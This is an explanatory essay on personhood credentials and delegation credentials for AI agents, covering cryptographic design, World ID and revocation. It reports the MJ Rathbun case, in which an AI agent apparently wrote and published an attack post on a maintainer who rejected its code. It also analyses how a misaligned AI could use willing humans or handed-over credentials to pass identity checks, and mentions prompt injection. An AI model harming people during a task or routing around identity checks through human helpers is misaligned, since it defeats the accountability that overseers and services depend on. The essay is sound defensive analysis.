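# Personhood credentials, delegation to AI agents, and the limits of proving whom an action serves

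## Four questions about an action: is a human present, who authorised it, whom does it serve, who answers for it

Websites often need to know whether a visitor is a person. For years they found out with small puzzles, such as lines of distorted letters, which people solved more easily than software did. AI systems now solve many of these puzzles, and they also produce convincing faces, voices and identity documents. Engineers have therefore turned to digital credentials, which a person obtains once, usually after some check in the physical world, and can then present to many services. A *personhood credential* is a digital credential, limited to one per person per issuer, that shows its holder is a real person without showing which one. A *delegation credential* is a signed record that a named or pseudonymous person has authorised a given AI agent to do given things for a given time. (An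 AI agent is software that pursues a goal over many steps without a human directing each one.)

Neither credential proves whose goals an action serves. This matters little while people act for themselves and software acts for people, but a good deal once a person freely and knowingly acts for an AI.

Two hypothetical customers, Dana and Ruth, rent servers from the same company. Dana opens an account, proves with a personhood credential that she is a real person, and pays for a server that runs day and night. A week later she signs for a parcel at her door. She does both because an AI that she trusts and has talked with for months asked her to. The server and the contents of the parcel are for the AI to use. Nobody has tricked or threatened her, and she knows she is dealing with an AI. Ruth uses the same kind of credential to open an account because she wants somewhere to keep her photographs,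 and she also signs for a parcel. Both women are real people with valid credentials, and the company has no reason to treat their accounts differently. Dana is a *cooperating human*, a real person with valid credentials who knowingly and willingly acts for an AI.

### What the company can check

Using a credential involves three parties. The *issuer* grants it; this might be a government office that inspects Dana's passport and confirms that she has not already had one. The *holder*, Dana, keeps it on her phone and decides when to use it. The *verifier*, in her case the hosting company, checks it. The issuer gives Dana an *attestation*, a signed statement that another party can check. An attestation is only as reliable as the judgement behind it. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024), a proposal from researchers at OpenAI, Microsoft, Oxford and elsewhere, defines the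 credential as certifying that the issuer *believes* the holder to be a real person who has not received one from it before.

A *digital signature* makes the statement checkable. The signer has two linked numbers, a private key that she keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. Her device uses the private key and the message to compute a third number, the signature. Anyone with the public key can test whether the signature fits the message, and changing even one letter of the message makes the test fail. There is no known practical way for a person or an AI system to produce a fitting signature without the private key. A valid signature is therefore strong evidence that something with access to the private key signed this exact message, but it is not evidence of why.

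A *zero-knowledge proof* lets the holder convince the verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A student could prove that she is a student without giving her name or university. In the same way, Dana's phone can compute a proof that she holds a valid personhood credential without sending the credential to the company. The company sees only a *service-specific pseudonym*, a number derived from the credential and the service's name, which lets it recognise her if she comes back but does not reveal who she is.

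### Four questions, four answers

Someone who looks at the server rental might want to know several different things about it.

Is a human present? This is a question about the moment of the action: whether a living person is doing it, or software.

The second question is who authorised the action, which depends on whether anyone gave permission and who had the right to give it. If Ruth tells an AI agent to rent a server for her, she is its *principal*, the party it acts for.

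Whom an action serves depends on the *intention served*, which is the goal that explains why the action was taken, and whose goal it is. A rough test is to imagine that the goal no longer exists. If Ruth lost interest in her photographs, she would cancel her server. Dana would cancel hers if the AI told her it no longer needed the server.

Who answers for it? *Accountability* means that an identifiable party can be called to answer for an action and be sanctioned for it.

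| | Is a human present? | Who authorised it? | Whom does it serve? | Who answers for it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Human for self:** Ruth rents a server | Yes | Ruth | Ruth | Ruth |
| **Human for AI:** Dana rents a server at the AI's request | Yes | Dana | The AI | Dana |
| **AI for human:** Ruth's agent rents a server on her instructions | No | Ruth | Ruth | Ruth to begin with, perhaps also the agent's maker |
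| **AI for itself:** an AI rents a server that no one asked it to rent | No | Nobody | The AI | Whomever a court holds responsible, if anyone can find them |

Ruth's own rental and Dana's differ only in whom the action serves. Other combinations are possible. Ruth's agent might have her valid authorisation to rent the server but use it for some purpose of its own, so that the rental does not serve her. An employee might rent the server for her firm, so that a human is present but the firm authorises the rental, benefits from it and answers for it. In ordinary life, though, the same person tends to fill all four roles, as Ruth does. Services that check whether a human is present can therefore usually take the other three answers for granted, and mostly they have.

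The column on whom an action serves is also the hardest to fill in. Dana's wish to help the AI explains why she said yes, but not why there is a server. If acting on that wish counted as serving herself, the same would be true of nearly every willing helper, and the question would be useless. But "the AI" may be too simple an answer. If the company that built the AI had trained it to talk users into renting servers, the goal would be the company's, and the AI would only be the channel for it. Ruth's agent raises the same problem. *AI Agents are not ready* contrasts human agency, which the law breaks down into pairs of one principal and one agent, with AI agents, whose behaviour is shaped by trainers, hosts, developers, tool providers and users. On that account, an AI agent has no single party to which it is loyal, and the table's answer of "Ruth" is correct only if her agent works as she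 hopes.

### Is liability enough?

Engineers who build identity systems have disagreed about which of these questions deserves an answer. One such argument took place in spring 2024 on the mailing list of a credentials group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes the web's technical standards. Daniel Hardman (2024) argued that people have a right to know whether they are dealing directly with another human or with technology acting for another human. Adrian Gropper (2024) disagreed where strangers and institutions are concerned. He did not want any corporation to insist on his live attention, and wrote that whether he delegates to his spouse or his bot is none of its business as long as he stays legally accountable for the outcome. He left dealings between two private people to trust and social norms.

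Harrison Tang, the chief executive of the people-search company Spokeo, suggested that people might treat an AI as they treat an estate agent or an attorney. Drummond Reed (2024) liked the comparison because it shows the importance of knowing whose interests an agent represents. He would want proof of whether he is dealing with a human or an AI agent at that moment and, in either case, whose interests that party represents.

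Joe Andrieu (2024) thought that both tests reduce to the question of who is legally liable for the other party's actions. "If you understand the liability, you'll understand their interests," he wrote, and someone who knows who is liable has little reason to care whether the other party is an AI. He took the web browser as his model, since people are held liable for what they do through one. He expected the courts to decide who is liable for an AI's actions, perhaps the operator, as with a drunk driver, or perhaps the manufacturer, as with the Ford Pinto, a car with a notoriously dangerous design. He also had a practical reason to focus on liability, which was that a service can require the other party to sign an attestation of legal accountability. He held that no remote check can establish that a human is present if the user is complicit, and that AI fakes are increasingly defeating video,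 photo and voice checks. Gropper agreed completely, and added that digital identity is interesting mainly to the extent that it makes accountability possible.

This plan is sensible for collecting damages, but it doesn't establish whose interests an action serves. Dana could honestly sign Andrieu's attestation. She is liable and has said so, but the server is still for the AI. Inferring interests from liability works for browsers because a browser has no interests of its own. It fails for Tang's attorney, who answers personally for much of her conduct while serving her client. Liability is still useful because a person with something to lose may refuse a request that looks dangerous. But a liable helper who sees no danger, or who cares more about the AI than about the penalty, will go ahead.

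Hardman replied that he and Andrieu were talking about different things. He conceded that if identity technology exists to make transactions accountable, the difference between a human and the human's tool is not particularly important, but he was thinking of relationships. Suppose a therapist goes on holiday and leaves an AI to counsel her patients without telling them. She is responsible for whatever it does, but Hardman argued that the patients have still lost something, because a relationship between people has turned into a transaction. In his view this harm comes before any visible consequence and matters "whether or not anybody ever finds out", but liability does little to address it if nobody does.

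The hosting company has no such relationship with Dana and might not care about this, but her neighbours could not dismiss it. If Dana wrote them friendly letters because the AI was trying to win their support, they would be dealing with a live human, as Hardman asked, but the AI's role would still be hidden from them. His right to know covers cases where a human hides behind an AI, whereas here the AI is hiding behind Dana.

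In April 2026, when the same list was arguing about posts written by AI, Gropper again defended the use of any tool by a person who takes full responsibility for the result. But in the thread that Herman (2026) forwarded, he also wrote that "we have no way to enforce human responsibility", and called this the only problem.

### Losing count and losing track

Renée DiResta's 2026 essay *We Need A Way To Prove Personhood Online* distinguishes two ways in which an internet built for humans breaks down. DiResta, who studies online manipulation at Georgetown University and co-wrote the 2024 proposal for personhood credentials, calls the first *Sybil collapse*, after the security term for a single party that poses as many. When one person can run a thousand convincing agents, every system that relies on counting people stops working, from product reviews and petitions to public consultations. The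 second is *attribution collapse*. An agent may pose *as* a human, carry out a task *on behalf of* someone, or make decisions *instead of* the person who deployed it. When outsiders cannot tell which of these is happening, it becomes unclear who is responsible.

Her example of attribution collapse is an agent that went by MJ Rathbun. It submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used charting library, and Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. The agent then published a blog post attacking him as weak and insecure. Its human operator stayed hidden and never had to take responsibility. Shambaugh said that whoever deploys an agent is responsible for it in theory, but in practice nobody can find out whose computer it runs on.

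A one-per-person credential directly remedies Sybil collapse. It would correctly count Dana as one person and a thousand helpers like her as a thousand. Attribution is harder in her case, and she does not quite fit DiResta's scheme, in which an AI always stands in for a human. DiResta reports, however, that agents have begun to give people tasks, that the chain of delegation is "starting to run in both directions", and that no protocol yet exists even for declaring such relationships.

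### Why AI safety researchers have reason to care

A misaligned AI is one whose goals differ from those its developers and users intended. It could do a lot over a network, but at some point it might need a person or a legal identity to sign a lease, pass an identity check, or accept a delivery. Identity checks therefore look like a natural barrier. Adler and colleagues base their proposal on AI systems being unable to pass as people offline or forge sound cryptography. They are mainly concerned with human fraudsters who use AI, not AI with plans of its own, but they also hope to reduce abuse by agents that misrepresent whose goals they serve. They mention a scenario they call speculative, in which agents run many "long con" schemes at once, such as infiltrating the volunteer communities that maintain important software.

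Dana gets the AI past both obstacles, since she has a body and a private key. It is unclear how many people would do what she does, and the evidence so far concerns paid work. *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (Becher, 2026) describes a site launched in February 2026 where AI agents hire people for deliveries, in-person checks and other physical errands, and reports that it connects hundreds of thousands of workers with agents. The market is probably less active than that figure suggests, as the reporter behind Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) earned nothing. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) anticipates an uglier market, in which AIs try to acquire "authenticity" from the most vulnerable people. Hiring people at least tends to leave a job listing and a payment record, whereas Dana works for free and her arrangement with the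 AI exists only in their conversations.

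## How a personhood credential works and what a valid proof establishes

Adler and colleagues set two requirements that every personhood credential system must meet, but they do not prescribe a single design. In an appendix, they sketch one way to meet the requirements with existing cryptography.

### Enrolment

After the government office checks Dana's passport and finds that she has no credential yet, her phone generates a private key and a matching public key. The office lets her add exactly one public key to its list of valid keys. The private key stays on her phone.

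The office can record that her passport number has been used to get a credential without recording which key went with it, and that is enough to turn her away if she comes back for a second one. It does have to be careful about what else it records. For example, someone could use a log of the exact time each key joined the list to work out whose key was whose.

The design relies on the fact that an AI system cannot present a passport in person. But Adler and colleagues would allow an issuer to accept a passport remotely, because its holder must at some point have completed in-person steps to get it. The physical check behind a credential may therefore be several years old, and a different organisation may have carried it out.

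### One secret, two services

When Dana opens an account at the hosting company, her phone proves that it holds the private key to some public key on the list, without revealing which one. If the list has a million keys, the company learns only that hers is one of them. If she instead sent her public key and signed a message with the private one, every service she used would receive the same public key, and any two of them could compare records and track her from one to the other.

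That proof alone would let her open a thousand accounts, since it would be true every time. The company therefore also needs her service-specific pseudonym. Adler and colleagues suggest computing it as a *nullifier*, a kind of number that comes from digital cash, whose designers had to stop people from spending the same coin twice. Vitalik Buterin (2025), in *Does digital ID have risks even if it's ZK-wrapped?*, gives the usual formula for it. (Buterin co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, and "ZK" is short for zero-knowledge.)

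N = H(s, service)

*N* is the pseudonym and *s* is a secret number on Dana's phone. *H* is a hash function, a calculation that turns any input into a number of fixed length. The same input always gives the same output, a slightly different input gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the input from the output. In Buterin's version, the issuer's public list contains H(s) in place of the public key.

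Suppose *s* is 5190. (A real secret has more than seventy digits, so nobody can find it by trying every possibility.) The outputs below are made up, but they behave as real ones would.

| Where the number appears | What goes into the hash | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The issuer's list | 5190 | 61902 |
| Hosting company, first visit | 5190, "hosting company" | 83116 |
| Hosting company, second visit | 5190, "hosting company" | 83116 |
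| Online marketplace | 5190, "marketplace" | 20574 |

The hosting company stores 83116 when Dana opens her account. If she tries to open another, her phone can only produce 83116 again, and the company can refuse the second account. The marketplace has stored 20574, so if the two companies compare records, they find no number in common. The issuer cannot help them, because it has 61902 and would need 5190 to compute 83116 or 20574.

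Dana might be tempted to send the company a made-up number and pass as a new customer. The zero-knowledge proof prevents this, because her phone has to prove the whole of the following statement:

*I know a number s such that H(s) is on the issuer's list and H(s, "hosting company") = 83116.*

The company has the list, its own name, and the number 83116, so it can check the proof without seeing *s*. If Dana had sent 83117, the statement would have been false, and her phone could not have produced a proof that passed.

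A very capable AI, like anyone else, cannot produce a valid proof without a secret on the list. But the computation is done by ordinary software, so an AI that has Dana's secret, or the use of her unlocked phone, could produce a valid proof without forging anything.

### Keeping to one each without keeping track

Adler and colleagues call their two requirements credential limits and unlinkable pseudonymity. *Credential limits* require an issuer to give each person only one credential and to reduce the damage when credentials change hands. The issuer can make credentials expire quickly, or check from time to time that the original holder still has hers. *Unlinkable pseudonymity* means that each service can know a holder by a pseudonym, but nobody can use the credential to connect what she does at different services, even if the issuer and all the services pool their records. Estonians, by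 contrast, can sign contracts online with their national identity card, which uses strong cryptography to show which citizen signed.

The requirements conflict when Dana loses her phone. If the office kept no link between her and her key, it cannot tell which key to cancel. If it gives her a new one anyway, the old key still works, and anyone could get a second credential by falsely reporting a lost phone. If the office did keep a link, that record could expose her. Adler and colleagues suggest back-up codes, encrypted records and short lifetimes, so that a lost key soon stops working. They also acknowledge that an issuer might accept an imperfect recovery process to protect privacy.

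Unlinkability applies only to the credential. Websites can still recognise Dana by the distinctive features of her browser, or by her bank card if she pays with one.

### Why several issuers

Adler and colleagues argue for several issuers, each limiting people to one credential, rather than either of two extremes. If people could have unlimited credentials, no issuer would have much power over them or need to know much about them, but services could not limit each person to one account or keep out people they had banned. Services could enforce these limits well if a single issuer gave each person one credential, but anyone who distrusted that issuer would have to accept it or stay out, and losing the credential would be serious.

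With a few issuers, people can choose one they trust and get a replacement elsewhere if something goes wrong. But a service that accepts three issuers may end up with three accounts per person. The authors think this is tolerable, since three accounts are much less useful to a fraudster than a hundred.

A service can reduce the overlap by choosing issuers whose holders are mostly different people, such as two states that each require residence. Issuers that rely on the same identity card could also check with each other, in some private way, whether an applicant has already used it. But the more closely issuers cooperate, the more they resemble the single issuer that having several was meant to avoid.

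### Documents, bodies and friends

An issuer needs a way to tell that an applicant is real and has not applied before. Adler and colleagues discuss three ways, which they call roots of trust, and say they disagree about which is best.

State documents are the obvious choice, because governments already try to give each person only one of each kind. Many passports contain a chip with cryptographically signed data, so an issuer can check them without relying on how they look. Other documents are weaker evidence. In the United States, remote checks of identity cards often depend on a photo or video, which AI tools can now fake. Buterin also points out that stateless people have no state documents, that people with several citizenships have more than one set, and that a hostile intelligence agency could print millions of identities for people who do not exist.

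Biometrics, such as scans of the iris or palm, do not depend on a state, and nearly everyone has the relevant body part. The issuer compares each new scan with those it already has, so it has to process very sensitive data. It also needs to be sure that the scanner works as claimed, which is hard to verify from outside. Accuracy may vary between demographic groups, and injuries can make a scan fail. Buterin adds that if a biometric credential became valuable enough, people might grow replica body parts to obtain extra credentials.

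In a *web of trust*, existing members vouch for newcomers, starting from a core of members whom the issuer has verified by some other method. This works well for establishing that a person exists, but not that she has only one credential, because someone with two separate social circles may get one from each. Adler and colleagues treat this as a defect that a service might fix by adding biometrics. Buterin regards it as an advantage because he wants people to be able to have more than one identity.

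### World ID

The main system in use is World ID, formerly Worldcoin. Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded Tools for Humanity, the company that developed it. Three of the 2024 paper's authors worked at OpenAI, and they thank a Tools for Humanity employee for explaining how such systems work, but state that they do not endorse any particular one.

Enrolment takes place at an Orb, a device that photographs the iris. Thubron's *Sam Altman's iris-scanning World project wants a billion users* reports that the Orb uses infrared cameras and depth sensors, converts the image into a code, and checks the code against a global database to ensure that each person registers only once. Tools for Humanity says that the Orb deletes its data after the check, that an encrypted copy goes to the user's phone, and that the codes exist only as fragments under *multi-party computation*, a technique that lets several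 computers compute a joint result without any of them seeing all the data. The company has published much of the Orb's design, but Adler and colleagues note that publishing schematics does not fully settle whether a given device follows them.

Dock, a vendor of digital-identity software, summarised a talk in which a World speaker explained why World uses irises. He said biometrics are the only widely available method that does not depend on legal identity systems, which leave out a great many people. World built its own hardware because it needed a camera that it could trust and that would sign its output.

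World ID works much like the example above. According to Worldcoin's developer documentation, the phone makes a fresh zero-knowledge proof for each check, and the resulting nullifier is unique to the application, so even colluding applications cannot match their users. A developer can also define separate "actions" within an application, and by default a person can verify once for each action, according to Worldcoin's *Technical Reference*. An application that ran one poll on Monday and another on Tuesday could limit everyone to one vote in each without learning whether the same people voted in both. Whether an application can tell that it has seen someone before therefore depends on what the developer puts into the hash.

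In April 2026 the company released a new version with accounts that work across several devices. Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations* reports that the new version also has single-use nullifiers, to make it harder for sites to correlate users. If a nullifier never appears twice, a service presumably needs another way to recognise a returning visitor, such as the account she opened the first time.

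In July 2026, Asianet Newsable's *Sam Altman-Backed World Turns 3* reported that World had more than 39 million users, but that Orbs had verified only a little over 18 million people. The Orb figure seems to have grown slowly since April, when Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reported 17.9 million sign-ups for World ID, about 1.1 million of them in North America. The company's goal is a billion. In October it made its World ID app available in more than 150 countries, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026). The app handles three types of proof, one of which, Proof of Human, still requires a visit to an Orb. Downloading the app is therefore no evidence that its user is a unique person, so a service that needs that evidence has to ask for the right proof.

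Several companies have begun to use it. Tinder, which tried it in Japan, is extending it to the United States so users can show that a real person is behind a profile. Zoom and DocuSign have integrated it, and World has a tool that lets musicians reserve concert tickets for verified humans. The investment firm VanEck has been testing an Orb in its office to verify employees. World is also working with the software companies Okta and Vercel on ways to check that a human approved an AI agent's actions.

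World has had a harder time with regulators. Kenya banned it a month after its launch in 2023. Regulators in Spain, Portugal, Hong Kong, Indonesia, Brazil and Bavaria have since banned it, suspended it or issued serious orders against it, mainly over privacy. Governments have lifted some of these restrictions.

How World recruited people also matters to anyone relying on its proofs. It gave people a cryptocurrency called WLD for having their irises scanned, and the offer reached the United States in 2025 (Weiss, 2025, *Americans can finally scan their eyeballs for crypto in return*). Someone who enrolled for the money may care little what happens to the credential afterwards. Adler and colleagues warned in general terms that such tokens complicate the relationship between issuer and holder. According to The Defiant's *World Enters 'Phase 3,' Extends Proof of Human to AI Agents*, World is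 now winding down growth through tokens and hopes to earn money from paid verification instead. That would give it customers who care whether its checks work well, but it would also earn more if services required checks more often.

### The European wallet

The EU Digital Identity Wallet is based on legal identity. A 2024 regulation requires every member state to offer, by around the end of 2026, a wallet app in which people can store official documents and show them online. Adler and colleagues list the wallet among projects that aim to disclose as little information as possible, and Buterin said in 2025 that people working on digital ID in Europe were taking zero-knowledge proofs increasingly seriously.

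A personhood credential discloses little about its holder, but it also lets a service tell whether two proofs came from the same person. If a wallet proves to an online shop that its holder is over 18 without showing her name, the shop cannot tell whether ten such proofs came from ten adults or one. To match the 2024 proposal, the wallet would need a pseudonym that stays fixed for each person at each service. The European regulation does provide for pseudonyms, but users generate these themselves and can replace them at will, so a service cannot use them to count people. An issuer could still build a personhood credential on top of the wallet, just as it could on top of a passport.

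### Privacy, exclusion and the power of issuers

Buterin accepts that zero-knowledge proofs solve much of the privacy problem. Today, a website that only needs to know a visitor's age often gets her whole identity document, but with a proof it would get only the answer. He still objects to limiting everyone to one identity, a problem these proofs don't reduce.

People who want to be anonymous usually keep more than one account, perhaps one under their own name and another for things they would rather keep separate. Buterin estimates that an average person can easily get about five Google accounts. He expects that applications that can limit each person to one account will do so, leaving people with less anonymity in practice than they have now.

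Buterin also worries about coercion. Anyone who learned Dana's secret could compute her pseudonym at every service and look up her activity there. A government might demand the secret, and an employer might make it a condition of a job. Buterin notes that the United States has begun to require visa applicants to make their social media accounts public. Designers could make coercion harder by having each service take part in computing its own pseudonyms, so that Dana could not prove them to anyone without the service's help. But every service would then have to keep a system running to do this, and a determined government could approach the services as well.

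Adler and colleagues' partial answer is that a service can allow each credential, say, three accounts with no visible link between them, and can accept credentials from several issuers. They leave open whether the law should give people a right to several verified pseudonyms in some settings. Buterin thinks any fixed, publicly known number of identities is risky, because a coercer who knows that each person has five can demand all five.

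He prefers a rising price for identities to a fixed limit on them, and he derives the price from voting. Suppose one user of a platform has ten times the resources of another and can therefore cast ten times as many votes. She also gains ten times as much from each vote, because she has ten times as much at stake, so voting is worth a hundred times as much to her. N identities bring N² times as much power as one, so they should cost N² times as much. The first would cost one unit, the second three more and the third another five. Ordinary people could afford a spare or two, while someone who wanted ten thousand would have to pay a hundred million units.

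Buterin admits that this would be hard to build. His realistic version is a world with many kinds of identity, where most people have some and each additional one takes more effort to get. This resembles having several issuers that each allow one credential per person, except that Adler and colleagues want services to be able to rely on a maximum number per person. Both arrangements fail if one issuer becomes so common that services stop accepting the others, which Buterin considers the biggest risk of identity systems that aim to be universal. World, with 18 million verified people, is nowhere near that point, but a billion would bring it much closer.

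Exclusion is a more immediate problem. The World Bank estimates that 800 million people lack official ID, so credentials that depend on state documents would shut them out at first. Refugees may struggle to keep a credential valid, and a hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents. Even where credentials are voluntary, readers may start to discount anything written by people without them. Adler and colleagues recommend keeping credentials optional for basic services, and they hope that issuers independent of the state will reach some people with no digital identity.

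The better argument for personhood credentials is that, without them, services overwhelmed by AI fraud may start to demand full identity documents from everyone, which would be worse for privacy and no better for people without papers. This is convincing as long as credentials replace document checks. If services add them where nobody had to prove anything before, users lose some freedom and gain little privacy.

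Issuers and large services would also gain power. An issuer might decide which services can use its credential, as in India, where private companies have to apply before they can identify people through the national Aadhaar system. Services decide which issuers to accept, and a ban becomes much harder to escape, fair or not. Adler and colleagues propose audits, open-source software and democratic oversight. These are sensible, but they depend on institutions behaving well over many years, and users without expertise in cryptography cannot easily check that an issuer keeps its promises.

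### What the hosting company can conclude

When Dana's proof passes, the hosting company can be confident that whoever sent it could use a secret on the issuer's list. It can also tell whether that secret has produced a pseudonym for this service before. Any further conclusion depends on assumptions about people and institutions.

To conclude that a real person enrolled, the company has to trust the issuer. A careless issuer might enrol someone twice, and a dishonest one could add keys for people who do not exist, whose proofs would also pass. The company must also assume that the person who enrolled still has the credential, although she might have lost or sold it since her last check. Even if she has it, the proof does not show whether she is at the keyboard or who will use the account once it is open.

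Adler and colleagues acknowledge that someone might verify a dating profile with her credential and then hand it to an AI agent to run a romance scam. The dating service would struggle to notice, since the handover comes after the check. It would need other evidence, such as an account that is active at all hours. They also expect that if a credential can open unlimited accounts at a service, "authentication farms" will appear, in which people verify accounts and pass them on to AI systems. This already happens with the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, which people solve for software for a fraction of a cent.

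One argument for the credential is that it limits scale. A scammer with one verified profile can approach far fewer victims than one with a thousand, and a person who spreads false stories from one account has no other accounts to amplify them. If the service catches either, it can suspend the credential, and they cannot simply come back under a new name. This remedies what DiResta calls Sybil collapse, but it helps much less where a single account is enough to do the harm.

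Dana wants a single account. She enrolled in person with her own passport, has never lent anyone her phone, and is sitting at the keyboard when she rents the server. Every assumption the company might make about her is correct, so she passes the check without lying. The check doesn't cover her reason for renting the server. Her phone computes the pseudonym from her secret and the company's name, so it would have sent the same pseudonym, 83116, if she had wanted the server for her own photographs.

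## How a person signs authority over to an AI agent

When Dana rented her server, the hosting company was at least dealing with a person. If an AI agent asks for a server instead, the company needs to know whether anyone sent it and what that person allowed it to do. In February 2026, the volunteers who maintain the charting library matplotlib had no way to find out either about an agent that was attacking one of them.

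### An agent nobody would claim

MJ Rathbun, the agent DiResta uses as an example of attribution collapse, ran on OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents that had come out only weeks earlier. Shambaugh, the maintainer it attacked, had turned down its code because matplotlib requires a human to take part in new contributions, and because he had written up that task for beginners to learn on. Nobody had claimed the agent when Shambaugh wrote, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, that one person could run a hundred like it with "zero traceability". He argued that hiring, journalism and the law are all based on the assumption that people can trace an action to an individual.

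The operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack and described the agent as a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. The agent had its own accounts and switched between models from several companies, so no one company could see everything it did. The operator supervised it with messages of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me", and denied having ordered the attack or read it before it was posted.

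In a later post under the same title, Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent wrote and published the attack on its own, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a person was posing as an agent. He based this on circumstantial evidence, such as a 59-hour stretch of continuous activity. Outsiders cannot get much better evidence. The agent's published description of its configuration largely matches the operator's, but the operator could also post to the agent's blog, and nobody has been able to verify either account. AI Incident Database's *MJ Rathbun*, which dates the attack to 11 February, identifies neither the operator nor the model.

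GitHub, where the agent submitted its code, could close the account, but it could not tell Shambaugh who had started the agent or what they had allowed it to do. Delegation credentials are meant to show both.

### Three tokens

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) presents the most detailed early design. It is meant to let a service verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts on behalf of a specific human, and that this human has permitted what the agent is trying to do.

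They build on two protocols that websites already use. OAuth 2.0 lets a traveller allow a calendar app to read her airline bookings without giving the app her password. The app gets a *token*, a piece of data it sends with each request. OpenID Connect adds information about who the user is. A company called an OpenID provider checks her login and vouches for her to other sites, as Google does when people log in elsewhere with their Google accounts.

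Suppose Ruth wants an agent to rent the server for her photographs. She logs in to her OpenID provider, registers the agent there, and signs a delegation. If she uses an agent from an AI company, the company could register it in the background. The agent can then show the hosting company three tokens.

| Token | What it contains | Who issues it |
|---|---|---|
| User's ID token | Information about Ruth, as in an ordinary login | The OpenID provider |
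| Agent-ID token | An identifier for the agent, and perhaps its documentation, abilities, limitations and links to other AI systems | The OpenID provider, after Ruth registers the agent |
| Delegation token | Hashes of the other two tokens, what the agent may do, when the permission expires and where to check whether Ruth has revoked it, and perhaps a summary of the agent's goal and an address for logs | Ruth, who signs it herself |

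The hashes tie the three together. If someone copied Ruth's delegation token and attached it to his own agent, that agent's ID token would have a different hash, and the company would notice the mismatch.

The company uses the provider's public key to verify the signatures on the two ID tokens, and Ruth's public key to verify the signature on the delegation. It recomputes the hashes, checks the expiry date and whether Ruth has revoked the permission, and compares the agent's request with what she allowed. If every check succeeds, the company knows that Ruth's key signed this permission for this agent.

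The agent's own token is useful even when nobody is dishonest. South and colleagues imagine a text-only agent that logs in to a medical portal with a physician's ordinary credentials. The portal gives it a patient's whole file, including a specialist's video assessment, which it cannot process. The agent makes a diagnosis from the rest, and the physician overlooks the standard caveat at the end. If the agent had used its own token, listing this limitation, the portal could have requested that a human review the video.

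### Limits that software can enforce

South and colleagues want ordinary software, outside the model, to enforce the limits Ruth sets for her agent. Telling the agent what not to do may not be enough, because a language model may misread an instruction, and an attacker can hide new instructions in a web page that the agent reads, a trick called *prompt injection*.

To make this practical, they suggest that Ruth write her wishes in plain English and let a language model turn them into formal rules, which she then reviews. She might write that the agent can use the folders for one project but not the financial ones, and the model would list the folders by name. They admit that she may miss a mistake in the translation, especially when the list is long. (Whether people read what they approve is a question in its own right.)

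The rules can restrict which resources an agent uses or which tasks it performs. South and colleagues recommend relying mainly on resource limits, because folders, databases and web addresses are easy to list, and a computer can refuse access to anything not on the list. A task such as "draft a financial report" is much harder to define in a form a computer can check, so they would treat task limits as guidance. This is sensible, but it means that the reliable part of a delegation restricts what the agent can access and not the purpose of that access. A file server can keep an agent out of a forbidden folder, but it can't detect when an agent reads a permitted folder for somebody else's benefit.

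A token like this would have helped Shambaugh only partly. GitHub could have used it to learn who was behind the agent. But the operator had told the agent to blog frequently and to respond to comments on its code without asking. A delegation that recorded those instructions would have allowed the agent to write a blog post about a rejected contribution.

### Taking permission back

A service can tell whether a token has expired by comparing the date in it with the current time. Revocation is harder to check because the signature remains valid after the signer changes her mind, so the service has to look up the token's current status.

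Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Authority*, describe a system built around checking that a grant of authority is still in force. They are executives of ChainIT, an identity company, and the white paper describes its own product, so it is evidence of how such a system could work rather than of how well it does. ChainIT records each grant in an entry that nobody can edit. If the person who made the grant lowers a limit or withdraws it, the system adds a new entry linked to the old one, so an auditor can see what an agent was allowed to do on any past date. A copy of the grant does not by itself entitle the agent to act, because whoever relies on it must check its current status. For a low-risk payment, a recent signed copy of the status may be enough, but a high-risk payment needs a live check.

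Even a live check can come too late if the agent has already started an action. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in a system that keeps its records on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together by adding one block of entries at a time. In the paper's example, Alice allows a trading agent to make trades of up to $50,000 for 30 days. The agent's behaviour starts to look suspicious, and she decides to revoke the permission while a $50,000 trade is waiting to go through.

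The proposed solution is to make every trade above $10,000 wait for 64 blocks, or about 13 minutes. A revocation takes about 20 blocks to become final. If Alice sends hers within the first 44 blocks, roughly nine minutes, it will be final before the trade goes ahead, and the trade will fail. If she sends it later, the trade may go through first. The delay protects people who are paying attention, but it slows down every large trade and doesn't help someone like Rathbun's operator, who left the agent running for days after the attack.

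### From person to agent to sub-agent

Agents can pass work on to other agents. South and colleagues describe a project-management agent that asks an accounting agent for figures and sends a description of what the user has authorised. The accounting agent translates this description into permissions in its own system, such as read-only access to two columns of one table, and the user or the first agent approves the translation. The accounting agent can later provide a receipt of what it did.

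This is safe only if each link in the chain can narrow the authority it received but not widen it. Suppose Ruth's agent hands the server rental to a specialised booking agent. Ruth signed the first grant, and her agent signs the second with its own private key.

| | Ruth's grant to her agent | Her agent's grant to the booking agent | What the booking agent may actually do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Rent servers, buy backups | Rent servers | Rent servers |
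| Companies | A, B and C | A and D | A |
| Monthly limit | €30 | €20 | €20 |
| Valid until | 31 December | 31 January | 31 December |

The second grant is too generous in two places. It includes company D, which Ruth never approved, and it lasts a month longer than her own. Neither matters if the hosting company checks both grants and allows only what appears in both. For a chain of *n* grants, the authority at the end is their intersection:

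A = G₁ ∩ G₂ ∩ … ∩ Gₙ

An intersection is never larger than any of the sets that go into it, so no agent in the chain can add to the authority Ruth gave. Blackburn and colleagues adopt the same principle. A stricter company could refuse the second grant because it overreaches. The hosting company also has to check whether Ruth has revoked the first grant, since the second may still look valid after she has.

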